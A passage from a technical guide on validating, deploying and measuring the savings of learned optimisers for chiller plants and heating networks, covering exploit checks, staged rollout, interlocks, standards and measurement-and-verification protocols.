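| Changed sensor | The saving changes when the sensor does | Errors in sensors that nobody changed |
| Other conditions | The saving disappears for no physical reason | Flaws that are present in every condition |

**Independent meter.** Suppose the meter on chiller 1 reads 10% low, and the optimiser moves 100 kW of electrical load to it from chiller 2. The plant's meters show a saving of 10 kW, but portable meters clamped around the cables show none. The building's main meter could also reveal the error, though 10 kW is hard to see when the building's total use varies by hundreds of kilowatts. Readings from the independent meters should stay out of the optimiser's data, or the search may exploit those meters too. The cooling delivered also needs an independent measurement,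 in case the plant is using less power because it is delivering less cooling.

In a chiller's energy balance, the heat passed to the condenser water should roughly equal the heat taken from the chilled water plus the compressor's power. Each heat flow is the water's mass flow times 4.19 kJ/kg°C times its temperature change. If chilled water flowing at 50 kg/s cools by 6 °C, it gives up 1,257 kW, and if condenser water flowing at 60 kg/s warms by 5.9 °C, it takes up 1,483 kW. The compressor should then be using about 226 kW, so a meter reading of 180 kW would leave about 46 kW unaccounted for.

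An error of 0.2 °C in the measured temperature change of the condenser water would account for 50 kW, so that gap does not prove the meter wrong. A change in the gap is more informative. If it grew from 5 kW under the old settings to 46 kW under the new ones at the same water flows, a faulty reading probably explains much of the saving.

Physics also sets a minimum for the compressor's power. To move 1,257 kW of heat from water at 7 °C (280 K) to water at 30 °C (303 K), even a perfect chiller needs 1,257 × 23 ÷ 280 ≈ 103 kW. A model that predicts 90 kW is wrong, however well it fits past data. A similar check would have exposed the aircraft brake exploit, because a 20-tonne aircraft landing at 70 m/s has 49 MJ of kinetic energy, and a brake that exerts no force cannot absorb any of it.

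Engineers can check a predicted saving with a second model whose errors are independent of the first's. In the example with 100,000 equally good settings, the first model predicts a saving of almost 9% for the top-ranked setting. The second would predict no saving on average, because the optimiser did not choose the setting for its score on that model. This check works only while the optimiser does not use the second model in its search. If it starts ranking settings by the average of both models, the engineers need a third for checking.

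A model based on physical equations, or one trained on data from a different period with recalibrated sensors, is less likely to share the first model's errors. Ten networks trained on the same records do not provide this independence.

Swapping sensors can help show whether a saving is real. With the low-reading meter on chiller 1, moving 100 kW to that chiller appears to save 10 kW. If a technician swaps the two chillers' meters and the operators repeat the move, the plant appears to use 10 kW more. A real saving would stay about the same after the swap. The engineers should keep the settings fixed and pause retraining during the test, because a retrained model can learn the new error and exploit it. They should not alter any sensor that an interlock depends on.

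**Other conditions.** The engineers should also try changes that ought not to affect the saving, because even a real saving can disappear when relevant conditions change. Colder condenser water, for example, saves no compressor energy when the compressors are off. Swapping two nominally identical chillers should make little difference, so if the saving disappears, it depended on something peculiar to one machine, as Thompson's circuit did. In a simulator, the engineers can halve the time step, which should barely change a real saving but would probably have stopped the creatures that drifted along by sinking into the ground.

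Passing one test leaves considerable doubt. Suppose half of a plant's surprising recommendations are exploits, and each test catches 80% of exploits but wrongly rejects 10% of real improvements. A recommendation that passes one test still has an 18% chance of being an exploit. If it passes two independent tests, the chance falls to about 5%. If an energy balance and a second model both rely on the same faulty flow meter, they are not independent, and passing both gives little more assurance than passing one.

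When a test exposes an exploit, the engineers should correct the flaw, run the search again and treat the new best solution as untested. They can keep the old exploit as a test case, since a corrected model should no longer rank it highly.

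## Testing the optimiser and giving it control in stages

An optimiser whose individual recommendations pass these tests may still run the plant badly, because the effects of its decisions accumulate and it will meet faults and weather that nobody tested. Engineers therefore hand over control in stages, each slightly riskier than the last. Many projects never reach a real plant. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of control methods, cites Wang and Hong's finding that only 11% of the reinforcement-learning studies they examined had reached a real building.

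### The stages

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the method, gives a typical order for testing and deployment: tests on data kept out of training, stress tests in a simulator, a trial alongside the working controller in which the new system's outputs are not used (often called shadow mode), limited live use, and full use only once the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to return to the previous controller. A plant with operators can add a stage in which the optimiser advises them before it acts by itself.

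| Stage | Who acts on the plant | What to measure | What justifies the next stage | What sends the project back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on records | The old controller | Prediction errors on later months, and the model's response to each setting | The model responds to every setting in the right direction and by about the right amount | It ignores a setting or contradicts physics |
| Simulation | Nobody | Cost, broken limits, machine starts, and behaviour in hot weather and with failed sensors | The benefit survives reasonable changes to the simulator | The benefit depends on one uncertain number |
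| Silent running | The old controller, while the optimiser's proposals go only to a log | Differences from the old controller, missing data, late or forbidden proposals | Several weeks without a forbidden proposal, and an explanation for every large difference | Live data differ from the training data |
| Advisory mode | Operators | Share of advice accepted, reasons for refusals, predicted and measured effects | The predicted effects appear on the meters | Operators keep refusing for the same reason |
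| Closed loop within narrow limits | The optimiser, with an operator able to stop it | Energy, service, wear, fallbacks and interlock trips | A confirmed saving in varied weather, and a successful fallback at high load | An interlock trip, repeated fallbacks or worse service |
| Wider limits | The optimiser | The same, recorded separately for the newly permitted settings | The same evidence again for each further widening | Any of the same events, after which the previous limits return |

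Some teams have to skip a stage. The Google and Trane team had no simulator, so it relied more on testing the model and on careful live operation.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) set out in *From Data to Valves* what each kind of test can establish for a system that controls chilled-water valves in hotels. A comparison in a simulator shows only how the controller performs in that simulator. Tests on records show how its choices relate to past data, and silent running shows whether its live advice is sensible. Only a live pilot shows how the controller affects the rooms. Their controller began running silently on 104 units in September 2026, and they claim only that it is fit to start a pilot.

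The team should write down the pass marks before each stage begins, or it may be tempted to accept any result. Ali and colleagues did this for a four-week silent run of a controller that retrains every night. Its typical valve command must stay within 5 percentage points of the original version's, and fewer than 10% of its commands may be at the ends of the range. These are reasonable marks for safety, but a controller that copied the original version would pass the first one without saving anything.

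A month without violations is also weak evidence that the optimiser is safe. A plant that breaks a limit once every ten days on average still has about a 5% chance of getting through 30 days without doing so (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A clean month therefore can't rule out a rate of three violations a month, and it gives almost no information about an event that happens once in ten years. Protection against rare events has to come from equipment that does not depend on the optimiser.

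### Testing whether the model responds to the settings

A model can predict a plant's records accurately and be useless for choosing settings. Suppose the old rules always ran two pumps, and the plant's power followed this formula:

power = 300 kW + 0.2 kW × cooling load in tons

A model that learns this formula will fit the records perfectly. If the optimiser then uses it to evaluate running one pump, the model will predict no change, because the formula does not include the number of pumps. Testing the model on more records collected under the same rules will not expose the fault, since those records also cover only two pumps.

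This happened in the Google and Trane trial, where the predictions of models trained mostly on data from the fixed rules sometimes did not depend on the actions at all. Luo and colleagues addressed this with unit tests, which software engineers use to check one small behaviour against a known answer. They took the data recorded at one moment, changed only one setting, and compared the predicted change with the expected one.

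In one test, the chillers were set to 42 °F, and the model had to predict how energy use would change if that setpoint moved up or down by 0.5 °F. As a rule of thumb, compressor power falls by 1.5% for each degree the setpoint is raised, so a compressor drawing 200 kW should use about 1.5 kW less after a 0.5 °F increase. A model that predicts no change has failed to capture the setpoint's effect, and one that predicts an increase in compressor power has the direction of the effect wrong.

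Besides the engineers' knowledge, the expected answers drew on groups of records in which the load and other conditions were similar. The combined score that the team used to judge new models is better when lower:

score = average over all relationships of (average error in the predicted change ÷ normalising value)

The normalising value puts different units on a common scale, so that an error of 100 gallons a minute does not outweigh an error of 2 °F. Luo and colleagues used the standard deviation of the expected trend for most relationships. For energy, they chose a constant by hand because the weather caused most of the variation.

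A model can have a low average error and still fail completely on one relationship. Suppose its normalised error is 0.1 on 29 relationships and 1.0 on the thirtieth, because it leaves out the pumps. Its average error is 0.13, which looks good. A team should therefore also set a separate pass mark for each setting that the optimiser will control.

Simulators trained on past records need the same tests. Ali and colleagues built one that predicted how a hotel room would respond by looking up similar moments in the past. The existing controller opened the valves when rooms were hot, so the records paired open valves with hot rooms. For some rooms, the simulator therefore predicted heat when a valve was open, although opening the valve actually cools the room. On 26 of 45 units, it also predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. Opening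 one simulated valve and watching the temperature and energy use would reveal both errors. The team corrected the energy predictions, but later abandoned the simulator and trained the controller directly on recorded changes.

Unit tests cover only the relationships that somebody thought to test, and their expected answers can be wrong. If a model fails a test, the engineers should check the expected answer before retraining the model, since a surprising prediction is occasionally correct.

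Engineers can also inspect the controller's logic, but this has limits. In the decision tree that Naug and colleagues copied from their cooling-tower policy, the first decisions depend on the wet-bulb temperature and the water temperature, as expected from the physics, but the tree is 17 levels deep. A similar tree for the valves has 28 levels and reproduces the original policy noticeably less well. Approving such a tree is useful only if the plant then runs the tree rather than the neural network it was copied from.

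### Simulation and a formal pass mark

Simulation lets engineers try a heatwave, a failed sensor and a stuck valve in one afternoon. They then have to decide whether the results are good enough. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a statistical rule for this. They test a trained controller under disturbances such as sensor noise, delays and drift, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. A second model then estimates *p*, the share of operating conditions in which the controller would fail. A margin *q* allows for the second model's mistakes on 500 other controllers. With a maximum acceptable failure rate of 5%, the rule is:

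- use the controller if p + q ≤ 5%
- reject it if p > 5%
- otherwise abstain, and leave the plant to PID or model predictive control

A controller with an estimated failure rate of 2% would pass if the margin were 2%, but the rule would abstain if the margin were 4%. Abstaining is useful as a third result because it separates a controller that needs more testing from a bad one, and the plant keeps running in both cases.

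On a simulated paper machine and a standard simulated chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers that passed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The formal guarantee is only that at most 10% of all the controllers judged will be both unsafe and approved. If the rule approves half of them, up to 20% of the approved controllers could be unsafe. The margin depends heavily on the 500 controllers used to set it. A safe controller contributes an error of zero, so if fewer than 50 of the 500 are unsafe, *q* is zero and the rule never abstains.

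Jang and colleagues tested only in simulation. If the simulator responds differently from the plant, a controller can pass by a wide margin and still fail on its first day of operation, and applying the rule would not predict the failure.

### The Darmstadt trial

The heating network in Darmstadt shows how large that difference can be. Every three minutes, the learned controller chose one of three actions for each of four components: the two heat and power units, the boiler and the main storage tank. It could switch each unit or the boiler off or set it to one of two temperatures, and it could charge the tank, discharge it or do neither. This gave 81 combinations (3⁴), before the software blocked those that would stop a heat and power unit too early. The plant's local controls still operated the pumps and valves.

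Lademann and colleagues compared the controller with the existing rules over 90 simulated days and three days on the real network.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Plant: rules | Plant: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
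| Mean runtime of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The simulation predicted an 18% reduction in cost, but the plant cost almost 4% more to run with the learned controller than with the rules. The controller ran stably throughout, so an engineer watching only for alarms might have considered the trial a success.

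The simulator was also wrong about how long the machines would run, and this error made the controller look worse than it was. In simulation, runs averaged 4.4 hours and the software required at least three. At most a fifth of the runs can therefore have lasted ten hours or more, so the controller was stopping most of them fairly soon after the software allowed it to. On the plant, runs averaged 10.8 hours, nearly the same as under the rules.

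Lademann and colleagues blame the poor use of storage on the lack of forecasts, the reward weights and the discount factor. These faults can't explain why the cost rose from 7.2 ct/kWh in simulation to 8.6 ct/kWh at the plant, because they were present in both. For the increase, Lademann and colleagues point to the mismatch between the simulator and the plant.

The team had tried to reduce this mismatch. *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, reports that an earlier simulation underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6% over 24 hours. After further calibration, the errors were 6% and 5% over two days. But several of the calibrated values were at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that the calibration was compensating for something missing from the model.

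A small error in total energy also doesn't show that the simulator predicts temperatures correctly. Hot water floats above cooler water in a storage tank, and three sensors per tank measure these layers only roughly. The controller switched often between charging and discharging, which may have mixed the layers differently in the plant than in the simulator. This could explain part of the temperature shortfall, but nobody has tested it.

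Three days is too short a test to settle most of these questions. A single machine can complete at most six 10.8-hour runs in 72 hours, so the average runtime is based on only a few runs. The cost difference is also under 4%, so a similar percentage of heat left in the tanks from before the test could roughly cancel it.

The larger temperature shortfall is harder to explain by a cold start. If the figure is an average over the whole 72-hour test, the extra 2.4 K amounts to about 173 kelvin-hours. To account for that, a cold start would have had to leave the water an extra 25 K too cool for about seven hours. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that this controller needed more work, but weak evidence about learned controllers in general, because it covered one research plant, with heat demand set by the experimenters.

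Other field tests had different results. In one, reported in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a learned controller kept indoor temperatures much closer to their targets than the best rule-based controller did over a two-month cooling season, without using more energy. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, found that simple rules, machine learning and optimisation cost the same in a real home-energy system. After a result like that, it usually makes sense to keep the simple rules. The Darmstadt team has also published its data. According to *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, the data cover model predictive control and a market-based controller, so others can check how those methods compared.

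### Silent running and advice

Silent running is a good way to find differences between the training data and the live plant. In the first weeks of the hotel trial, Ali and colleagues found that the fans were off in 23% of the readings from one type of unit, although the training data had shown them always on. The controller's commands for these units also jumped between the extremes of the valve's range. The team could not yet calculate energy results because an energy meter needed repair. Each of these problems could have caused trouble in closed loop, but none affected guests during silent running.

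Silent running can't show the effect of a series of decisions, because the old controller keeps returning the plant to its usual state. Suppose the chilled water is at 7 °C and the optimiser may raise it by 0.5 °C every five minutes. In silent running, the optimiser proposes 7.5 °C each time because the old controller keeps the water at 7 °C, so the log contains only small changes that look harmless. In closed loop, repeating that 0.5 °C increase could take the water to 13 °C within an hour if no limit stopped it. A fixed upper limit prevents the most extreme temperatures, and a simulation can show where repeated changes lead if it predicts the plant well enough.

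In advisory mode, the proposals affect the plant, so engineers can compare predicted effects with measured ones. But a system that makes a recommendation every five minutes produces 96 in an eight-hour shift, far more than an operator can examine properly. A plant can keep this stage manageable by testing a few slow settings, such as the number of towers running, and reviewing them once an hour.

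Operators' reasons for rejecting the optimiser's advice are often the most useful result. If they repeatedly reject advice to run one pump at night, someone should find out whether running it then violates a requirement missing from the constraints. A high acceptance rate is harder to interpret, because operators may trust the system or may have stopped checking its advice.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe a system that tries each candidate action in a digital twin of a data centre and replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. An expert can then approve the result, change it or choose a more conservative strategy. The best policy used 4.09% less energy than the usual rules, but this comparison took place in the twin, not in the data centre itself.

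The twin's predictions of total cooling power had an average error of 1.86%, so the saving is larger than the typical error. However, the policies were also trained in that twin. If it underestimates power at low fan speeds, training will favour those speeds, and testing the policies in the same twin won't reveal the error.

Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of data-centre respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. An advisory stage lets operators judge the optimiser for themselves before they lose direct control.

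### Closed loop within narrow limits

Google's 2018 direct-control system had eight safety mechanisms, according to DeepMind. The main ones acted at different points between the prediction and the equipment.

The AI system first estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. The software then checks the chosen action against limits written by the data centre's operators. After the action reaches the site from the cloud, the local control system checks it again against its own limits.

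The second check protects the plant if the cloud software has a bug or the message arrives damaged. It protects less against a wrong limit if both lists of limits come from the same source. If an engineer types 54 °F instead of 45 °F in a shared spreadsheet, both checks will accept water that is too warm. The two lists should therefore have different authors, or at least different reviewers.

Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its old rules without interruption. Google also kept the system within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed. DeepMind acknowledged that this reduced the possible saving and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. It reported that the system still achieved an average saving of about 30% after a few months.

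In the Google and Trane trial, the optimiser could act only after an operator turned a switch. Either company could turn the optimiser off, and it could resume only after Trane turned the switch again.

In Darmstadt, by contrast, the learned controller resumed automatically once the tank's temperature was back in range. Automatic resumption keeps a long test going, but it can hide a bad controller. The optimiser might repeatedly let the tank cool to its limit, then take over again after the rules had reheated it. The plant would be unharmed, and the energy figures could look good if the analysis excluded the hours when the rules were in control. An engineer should therefore count every fallback and include the energy used during it in the result.

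Ali and colleagues propose automatic rules for moving individual units between silent running and control. A unit can start taking commands after at least five hours if its predicted rate of violations is below 40%, and it loses control if the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap between the two thresholds stops a unit from switching back and forth. But under these rules an optimiser could break its limits half the time and keep control, which would be unacceptable in most plants. It would be better to base the threshold on the old controller's violation rate, so that the optimiser loses control when it is clearly worse.

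Fixed limits on each command add protection that training can't weaken. The hotel software lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a single bad command can do little damage. But the valve then needs 50 minutes to go from closed to fully open, which may be too slow when a conference room fills up. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a house in which a fixed layer blocked any heating setpoint below 17 °C, whichever controller sent it.

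Engineers should widen the limits one at a time. If the chilled water has never been above 45 °F, a year of good results is little evidence of how the plant will run at 48 °F, and changing the minimum water flow in the same week would make any problem harder to trace. Engineers should also check a new version of the model before it takes over. The hotel team scores each night's new model on data from Sundays left out of its training, and can restore the previous version by copying one file. Sundays alone seem a poor sample, because the hotel may be busy with business guests during the rest of the week.

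### Why interlocks stay separate, and what a fallback cannot repair

The checks above are all software for keeping the plant running well. An interlock has to work when they fail, so it should share as little as possible with the optimiser. If both use the same temperature sensor and it reads 5 °C too low, the optimiser will overheat the equipment and the interlock will not react. A shared computer or network creates the same problem.

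For the same reason, the optimiser must have no way to change an interlock's trip point. If it could, it might raise the trip point because that would permit cheaper operation. Operators also need to be sure that the interlock still behaves as it did when they last tested it, which they can't be if the interlock retrains every night.

Even an independent interlock can become inadequate if the optimiser causes it to be needed more often. Suppose the pressure in a vessel used to reach the trip point once in ten years, and the interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed. An accident would then be expected about once in 1,000 years. If an optimiser runs the vessel closer to its limit and the pressure reaches the trip point every year, an accident would be expected about once in 100 years. Engineers should therefore treat each trip as a failure of the optimiser, even if the interlock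 worked.

A fallback controller takes over the plant in whatever condition the optimiser left it. Suppose the optimiser has let a 10 m³ hot-water tank cool from 70 to 45 °C. Reheating it takes about 290 kWh, so a boiler with 100 kW to spare needs almost three hours. If production needs hot water immediately, switching to the fallback controller won't supply it in time.

The condition that triggers the fallback matters as much as the fallback rules. In Darmstadt, the rules took over if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left the 45–85 °C range. The target at the top of the tank was 70 °C, so an average shortfall of 3.5 K would not normally trigger the fallback. The range protected the system from extreme temperatures but did not ensure that the supply met its target. A separate trigger could return control to the rules if the supply stayed more than 2 K below target for an hour.

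A fallback also can't undo wear from frequent starts, recover water that has evaporated, or correct a faulty sensor that its own rules rely on. If the optimiser has been running for a year, those rules may be out of date because nobody has adjusted them for a replaced pump or a new wing of the building. The team should regularly test switching to the old rules, including at high load, and keep them ready for use at any time.

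### What standards and law require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both use safety integrity levels, numbered from 1 to 4. For a function that acts rarely, level 2 means it fails between once in every 100 and once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

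An energy optimiser that only chooses setpoints is normally part of the ordinary control system and does not need a safety integrity level. Under IEC 61511, the safety system should be separate enough that a fault in ordinary control can't disable it. The hazard study still has to cover what happens if the optimiser fails, and plant staff should review the study if the optimiser changes how often the protections act.

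Stricter requirements apply if the study relies on the optimiser to prevent an accident, for example by always keeping a reactor below a certain temperature. IEC 61511 allows a plant to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system. For anything more, the function has to meet the safety standard, which is very difficult for a neural network that changes with its data. IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in safety software at level 2 and above. These standards are not laws in themselves, but regulators often use them to judge good practice. A chiller in an office building usually falls under refrigeration and machinery standards instead of IEC 61511.

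The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. The act's introductory text gives water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as examples.

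An optimiser that only lowers a heating company's fuel bill is unlikely to be classified as high-risk if independent protections prevent its failures from causing harm. The classification is less clear if a failure could leave a hospital without heat in winter. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

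These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review). For AI that is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that certain EU safety laws already cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. A project that starts now could easily still be running on both dates, so it makes sense to keep the necessary records from the start.

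In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies ask operators of critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI, check that a use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe way to fail. The guidance is not binding, but it is relevant to almost any optimiser that connects to a plant's controls, including one that only gives advice, because the connection can give an attacker a way in.

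The table applies these rules to four possible uses. Its answers are general, and a particular plant's details could change them.

| Use | Functional safety standards | High-risk under the EU AI Act | Guidance on operational technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises an office building's operators on chilled water | No safety level for the optimiser | Unlikely | Useful, though written for critical infrastructure |
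| Controls cooling at a large data centre, with independent protections | No safety level for the optimiser, but a review of what its failure could cause | Unlikely if a failure can't endanger people or property | Applies |
| Sets heat production for a city's heating network | The same, plus a check on how often protections act | Depends on what happens to customers if it fails | Applies |
| Decides when to shut down a boiler to prevent an explosion | Full requirements for a safety function | Likely if the boiler supplies a public heating network | Applies, with particular caution about AI in safety decisions |

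## Measuring the saving and reading published results

Once the optimiser is running the plant, its owner will want to know how much it saves. A meter can't answer this, because the saving also depends on the baseline, the energy the plant would have used under its old rules. APPA (2020), an association for people who manage university buildings, describes evaluation as an attempt to measure "what did not happen". The usual calculation is:

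saving = adjusted baseline − measured use

The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a US federal power agency, defines the adjusted baseline as the energy use of an earlier period, adjusted to different operating conditions. Suppose a plant's meter recorded 500 MWh last June and 450 MWh this June with an optimiser, a drop of 10%. If this June was cooler and the plant would have used only an estimated 470 MWh under the old rules, the adjusted baseline is 470 MWh and the saving is 20 MWh, or about 4%.

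### Three ways to estimate the baseline

The most common method is a before-and-after model. Engineers fit a formula to the plant's old energy use, with inputs such as weather and load. They then enter the new period's values to estimate how much energy the plant would have used under the old rules.

Franconi (2017) separates two errors in such a model. Bias is how far the model's total prediction is too high or too low, and should be close to zero. Random error is how far individual predictions miss, which engineers usually express as a percentage of average use. If a plant uses 10 MWh a day and the model typically misses by 1 MWh, the random error is 10%. Over 90 days the misses partly cancel, so the daily average is uncertain by only about 0.1 MWh (1 ÷ √90), or 1%.

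That calculation assumes that each day's miss is independent of the previous day's. In practice a model that predicts too little on Monday of a humid week will probably do so on Tuesday as well, which Franconi notes makes the saving less certain. A standard correction uses the correlation ρ between one day's error and the next:

effective number of days = n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, the 90 days give as much information as 22.5 independent days, and the uncertainty doubles to 2.1%. The 95% range is about four percentage points either side of the estimate, so a saving of 9% would be clearly distinguishable from zero but a saving of 3% would not.

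Measuring for more days doesn't help if something else changed at the same time as the controller. A new tenant, a replaced pump and a clean heat exchanger all alter energy use, and the formula includes their effects in the saving credited to the optimiser. Evonik's 6% steam reduction is a before-and-after figure with this weakness.

Alternating the controllers daily largely avoids the problem, because both work with the same pumps, tenants and dirt. A week has an odd number of days, so over a fortnight each controller also gets every day of the week once. The main error is carry-over from one day to the next. Suppose the two controllers are equally good and each needs 5,000 kWh a day. If the optimiser leaves the building slightly warm at the end of its day, 100 kWh of cooling moves to the next morning, when the old rules are in control. The meters then show 4,900 kWh for the optimiser and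 5,100 for the old rules, a false saving of almost 4%.

If the building recovers within the first few hours after each handover, leaving out those hours removes the extra 100 kWh from the rules' total. The optimiser's measured use is still 100 kWh too low, so about half of the error remains. Comparing the building's temperature at the start and end of each day would show whether the results contain this error. A day is probably too short for a plant with a large storage tank, so the controllers should alternate weekly or less often.

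One of two similar plants can run the optimiser while the other keeps the old rules, in the same weather. Any difference in the plants' normal energy use will still distort the comparison. Suppose plant A uses 4% more than plant B under the same controls, and the optimiser really saves 6%. If B gets the optimiser, it uses 94 units against A's 104, an apparent saving of 9.6%. If A gets it instead, the apparent saving is only 2.2%. Swapping the controllers halfway through and averaging the two results gives 5.9%, close to the true saving.

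### What the standard protocols require

Energy-service companies are often paid according to what they save, so the industry has written protocols for settling the figure. The best known is the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), owned by EVO, the non-profit Efficiency Valuation Organization. It offers four options:

| Option | What the engineers measure | Possible use for a chiller-plant optimiser |
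|---|---|---|
| A | The most important quantity at the changed equipment, with estimates for the rest | A single pump whose running hours are known |
| B | All the energy used by the changed equipment | Chillers, towers and pumps with their own meters |
| C | The whole site's energy | An optimiser that also affects the building's fans |
| D | A simulation, calibrated against measurements | A plant with no records from before the change |

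Option C can easily miss a small saving. According to WatchWire, an energy-software vendor, the protocol's 2016 edition advises sites with just monthly data to use Option C only if they expect to save more than 10%. The data centre in the earlier example cut its site energy by 1.6%, so it would need more frequent readings or separate meters on the cooling equipment.

Under EVO's *IPMVP Company Qualification*, a project can claim to follow the protocol only if its engineers write a complete measurement plan, name the option they use and state which edition they followed. EVO describes the protocol as mainly non-prescriptive, so two competent teams could follow it and reach different figures. A buyer who is offered "IPMVP savings" should ask for the plan and check that it predates the result.

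ASHRAE Guideline 14 is more statistical. It covers measurements of the changed equipment, measurements of the whole building, and calibrated simulation, and sets compliance requirements (Haberl, 2023). According to *What is ASHRAE Guideline 14?*, a summary by the software company Tango Analytics, these include a requirement on the overall uncertainty of the saving. That makes the guideline useful even to a plant with no contract to settle, because a reported saving of 9% is more informative with a margin of error, such as plus or minus 4 percentage points.

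The current edition of ASHRAE's *Measurement of Energy, Demand, and Water Savings* (2023) applies to industrial facilities as well as buildings, while an earlier edition excluded major industrial process loads. The 2023 edition also covers water use, which an energy optimiser may increase.

### The Google and Trane trial

Luo and colleagues ran a trial whose design other plants could mostly copy. For three months, they alternated daily between the learning system and Trane's rules at each of the two sites. They excluded the two hours after each switch, sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the two controllers only within the same band. They then averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each band. The learning system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

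Engineers had retuned Trane's rules while preparing the sites for the trial, so the rules were a demanding baseline. Luo and colleagues infer that an average plant would probably save more. It might, but the extra saving would come from retuning, which a plant can do without buying an optimiser.

The learning system also stayed within its limits on water temperatures and other readings about as often as the rule-based controller did. This matters as much as the percentage savings, because a controller can always save energy by cooling less.

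An invented example with two weather bands shows why the sorting is necessary.

| | Mild hours | Hot hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average power under the rules | 300 kW | 600 kW |
| Average power under the optimiser | 255 kW | 570 kW |
| Saving | 15% | 5% |

Suppose each controller runs for 1,000 hours, and 55% of all the hours are mild. Comparing average power without the bands gives an answer that depends on who happened to get the mild weather:

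| Mild hours under the rules | Mild hours under the optimiser | Apparent saving without bands |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 27% |
| 54% | 56% | 10.1% |
| 55% | 55% | 8.8% |
| 70% | 40% | −14% |

The optimiser is the same in every row. If the engineers compare the controllers within each band and then combine the bands by their share of all the hours, they get 8.8% every time:

rules: 0.55 × 300 + 0.45 × 600 = 435 kW

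optimiser: 0.55 × 255 + 0.45 × 570 = 396.75 kW

The second row shows that alternating days alone would not be enough, because even a difference of two percentage points in the share of mild hours adds more than one percentage point to the saving.

The averaging method also matters. Averaging the two percentages by time gives 10.5% (0.55 × 15 + 0.45 × 5), because it counts a mild hour as much as a hot one that uses twice the energy. The owner pays for kilowatt-hours, so the energy-weighted figure of 8.8% is the right one for the bill. Luo and colleagues' description of their average could fit either method.

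The trial ran between the cool and warm seasons. Luo and colleagues expect similar results through the year because conditions varied during the trial, but they found that the system saved less in hot weather and at high loads. In the invented plant, the saving would fall to 6.8% in a year when 70% of the hours are hot. A site with long, hot summers is therefore likely to save less than a spring or autumn trial suggests. If results are reported for each band, the site's engineers can recalculate the average for their own climate.

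Luo and colleagues, who all worked for the companies that ran the trial, give the savings as approximate figures without a margin of error. The model was also retrained every day, so the 9% and 13% savings are averages over many versions of the controller. Still, the comparison used real meters, a strong baseline and two different buildings, and few published results have all of these.

### What happens when weak tests are removed

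Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, collected every peer-reviewed field test of these methods they could find in building heating and cooling. They found 104 papers describing 206 tests, while about 96% of the research papers on the subject contained no field test at all. They then kept only tests that met three conditions:

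- The baseline came from measurements, not a simulation.
- The controller ran the whole building or a large part of it.
- The test lasted at least seven days.

Only 53 tests, from 29% of the papers, met these conditions. The other papers aren't necessarily wrong, and some tests were excluded because their papers lacked enough detail. But the excluded tests tended to report larger savings. In commercial buildings, controllers that ran part of a building reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for those that ran all of it. In homes, tests shorter than a week reported average cost savings of 57%, compared with 22% for longer ones.

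Khabbazi and colleagues offer a likely cause for each difference. A simulated baseline can be wrong by 10–20%, as much as the saving itself, and researchers who tune the simulation by hand may unintentionally make the old controller look worse than it is. In a short winter test, the new controller starts with warm walls and leaves them cooler, so the old controller uses extra energy to reheat them after the test ends. The three-day Darmstadt trial would not have met the seven-day condition, although its result was unfavourable to the learned controller.

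In the remaining tests, the average energy saving was 15% in commercial buildings and 22% in homes. The average cost savings were 13% and 16%. These averages weight each test by its length. For example, a five-day test that saved 40% and a 95-day test that saved 10% would average 11.5%, instead of 25% with equal weights. This reduces the influence of lucky short tests, but a few long ones can determine the average.

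Energy savings ranged from −0.4% to 60.4%, so the averages do not reliably predict the saving in any one building. The averages also combine results measured against strong and weak baselines, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures. Only 9% of the papers gave a confidence interval.

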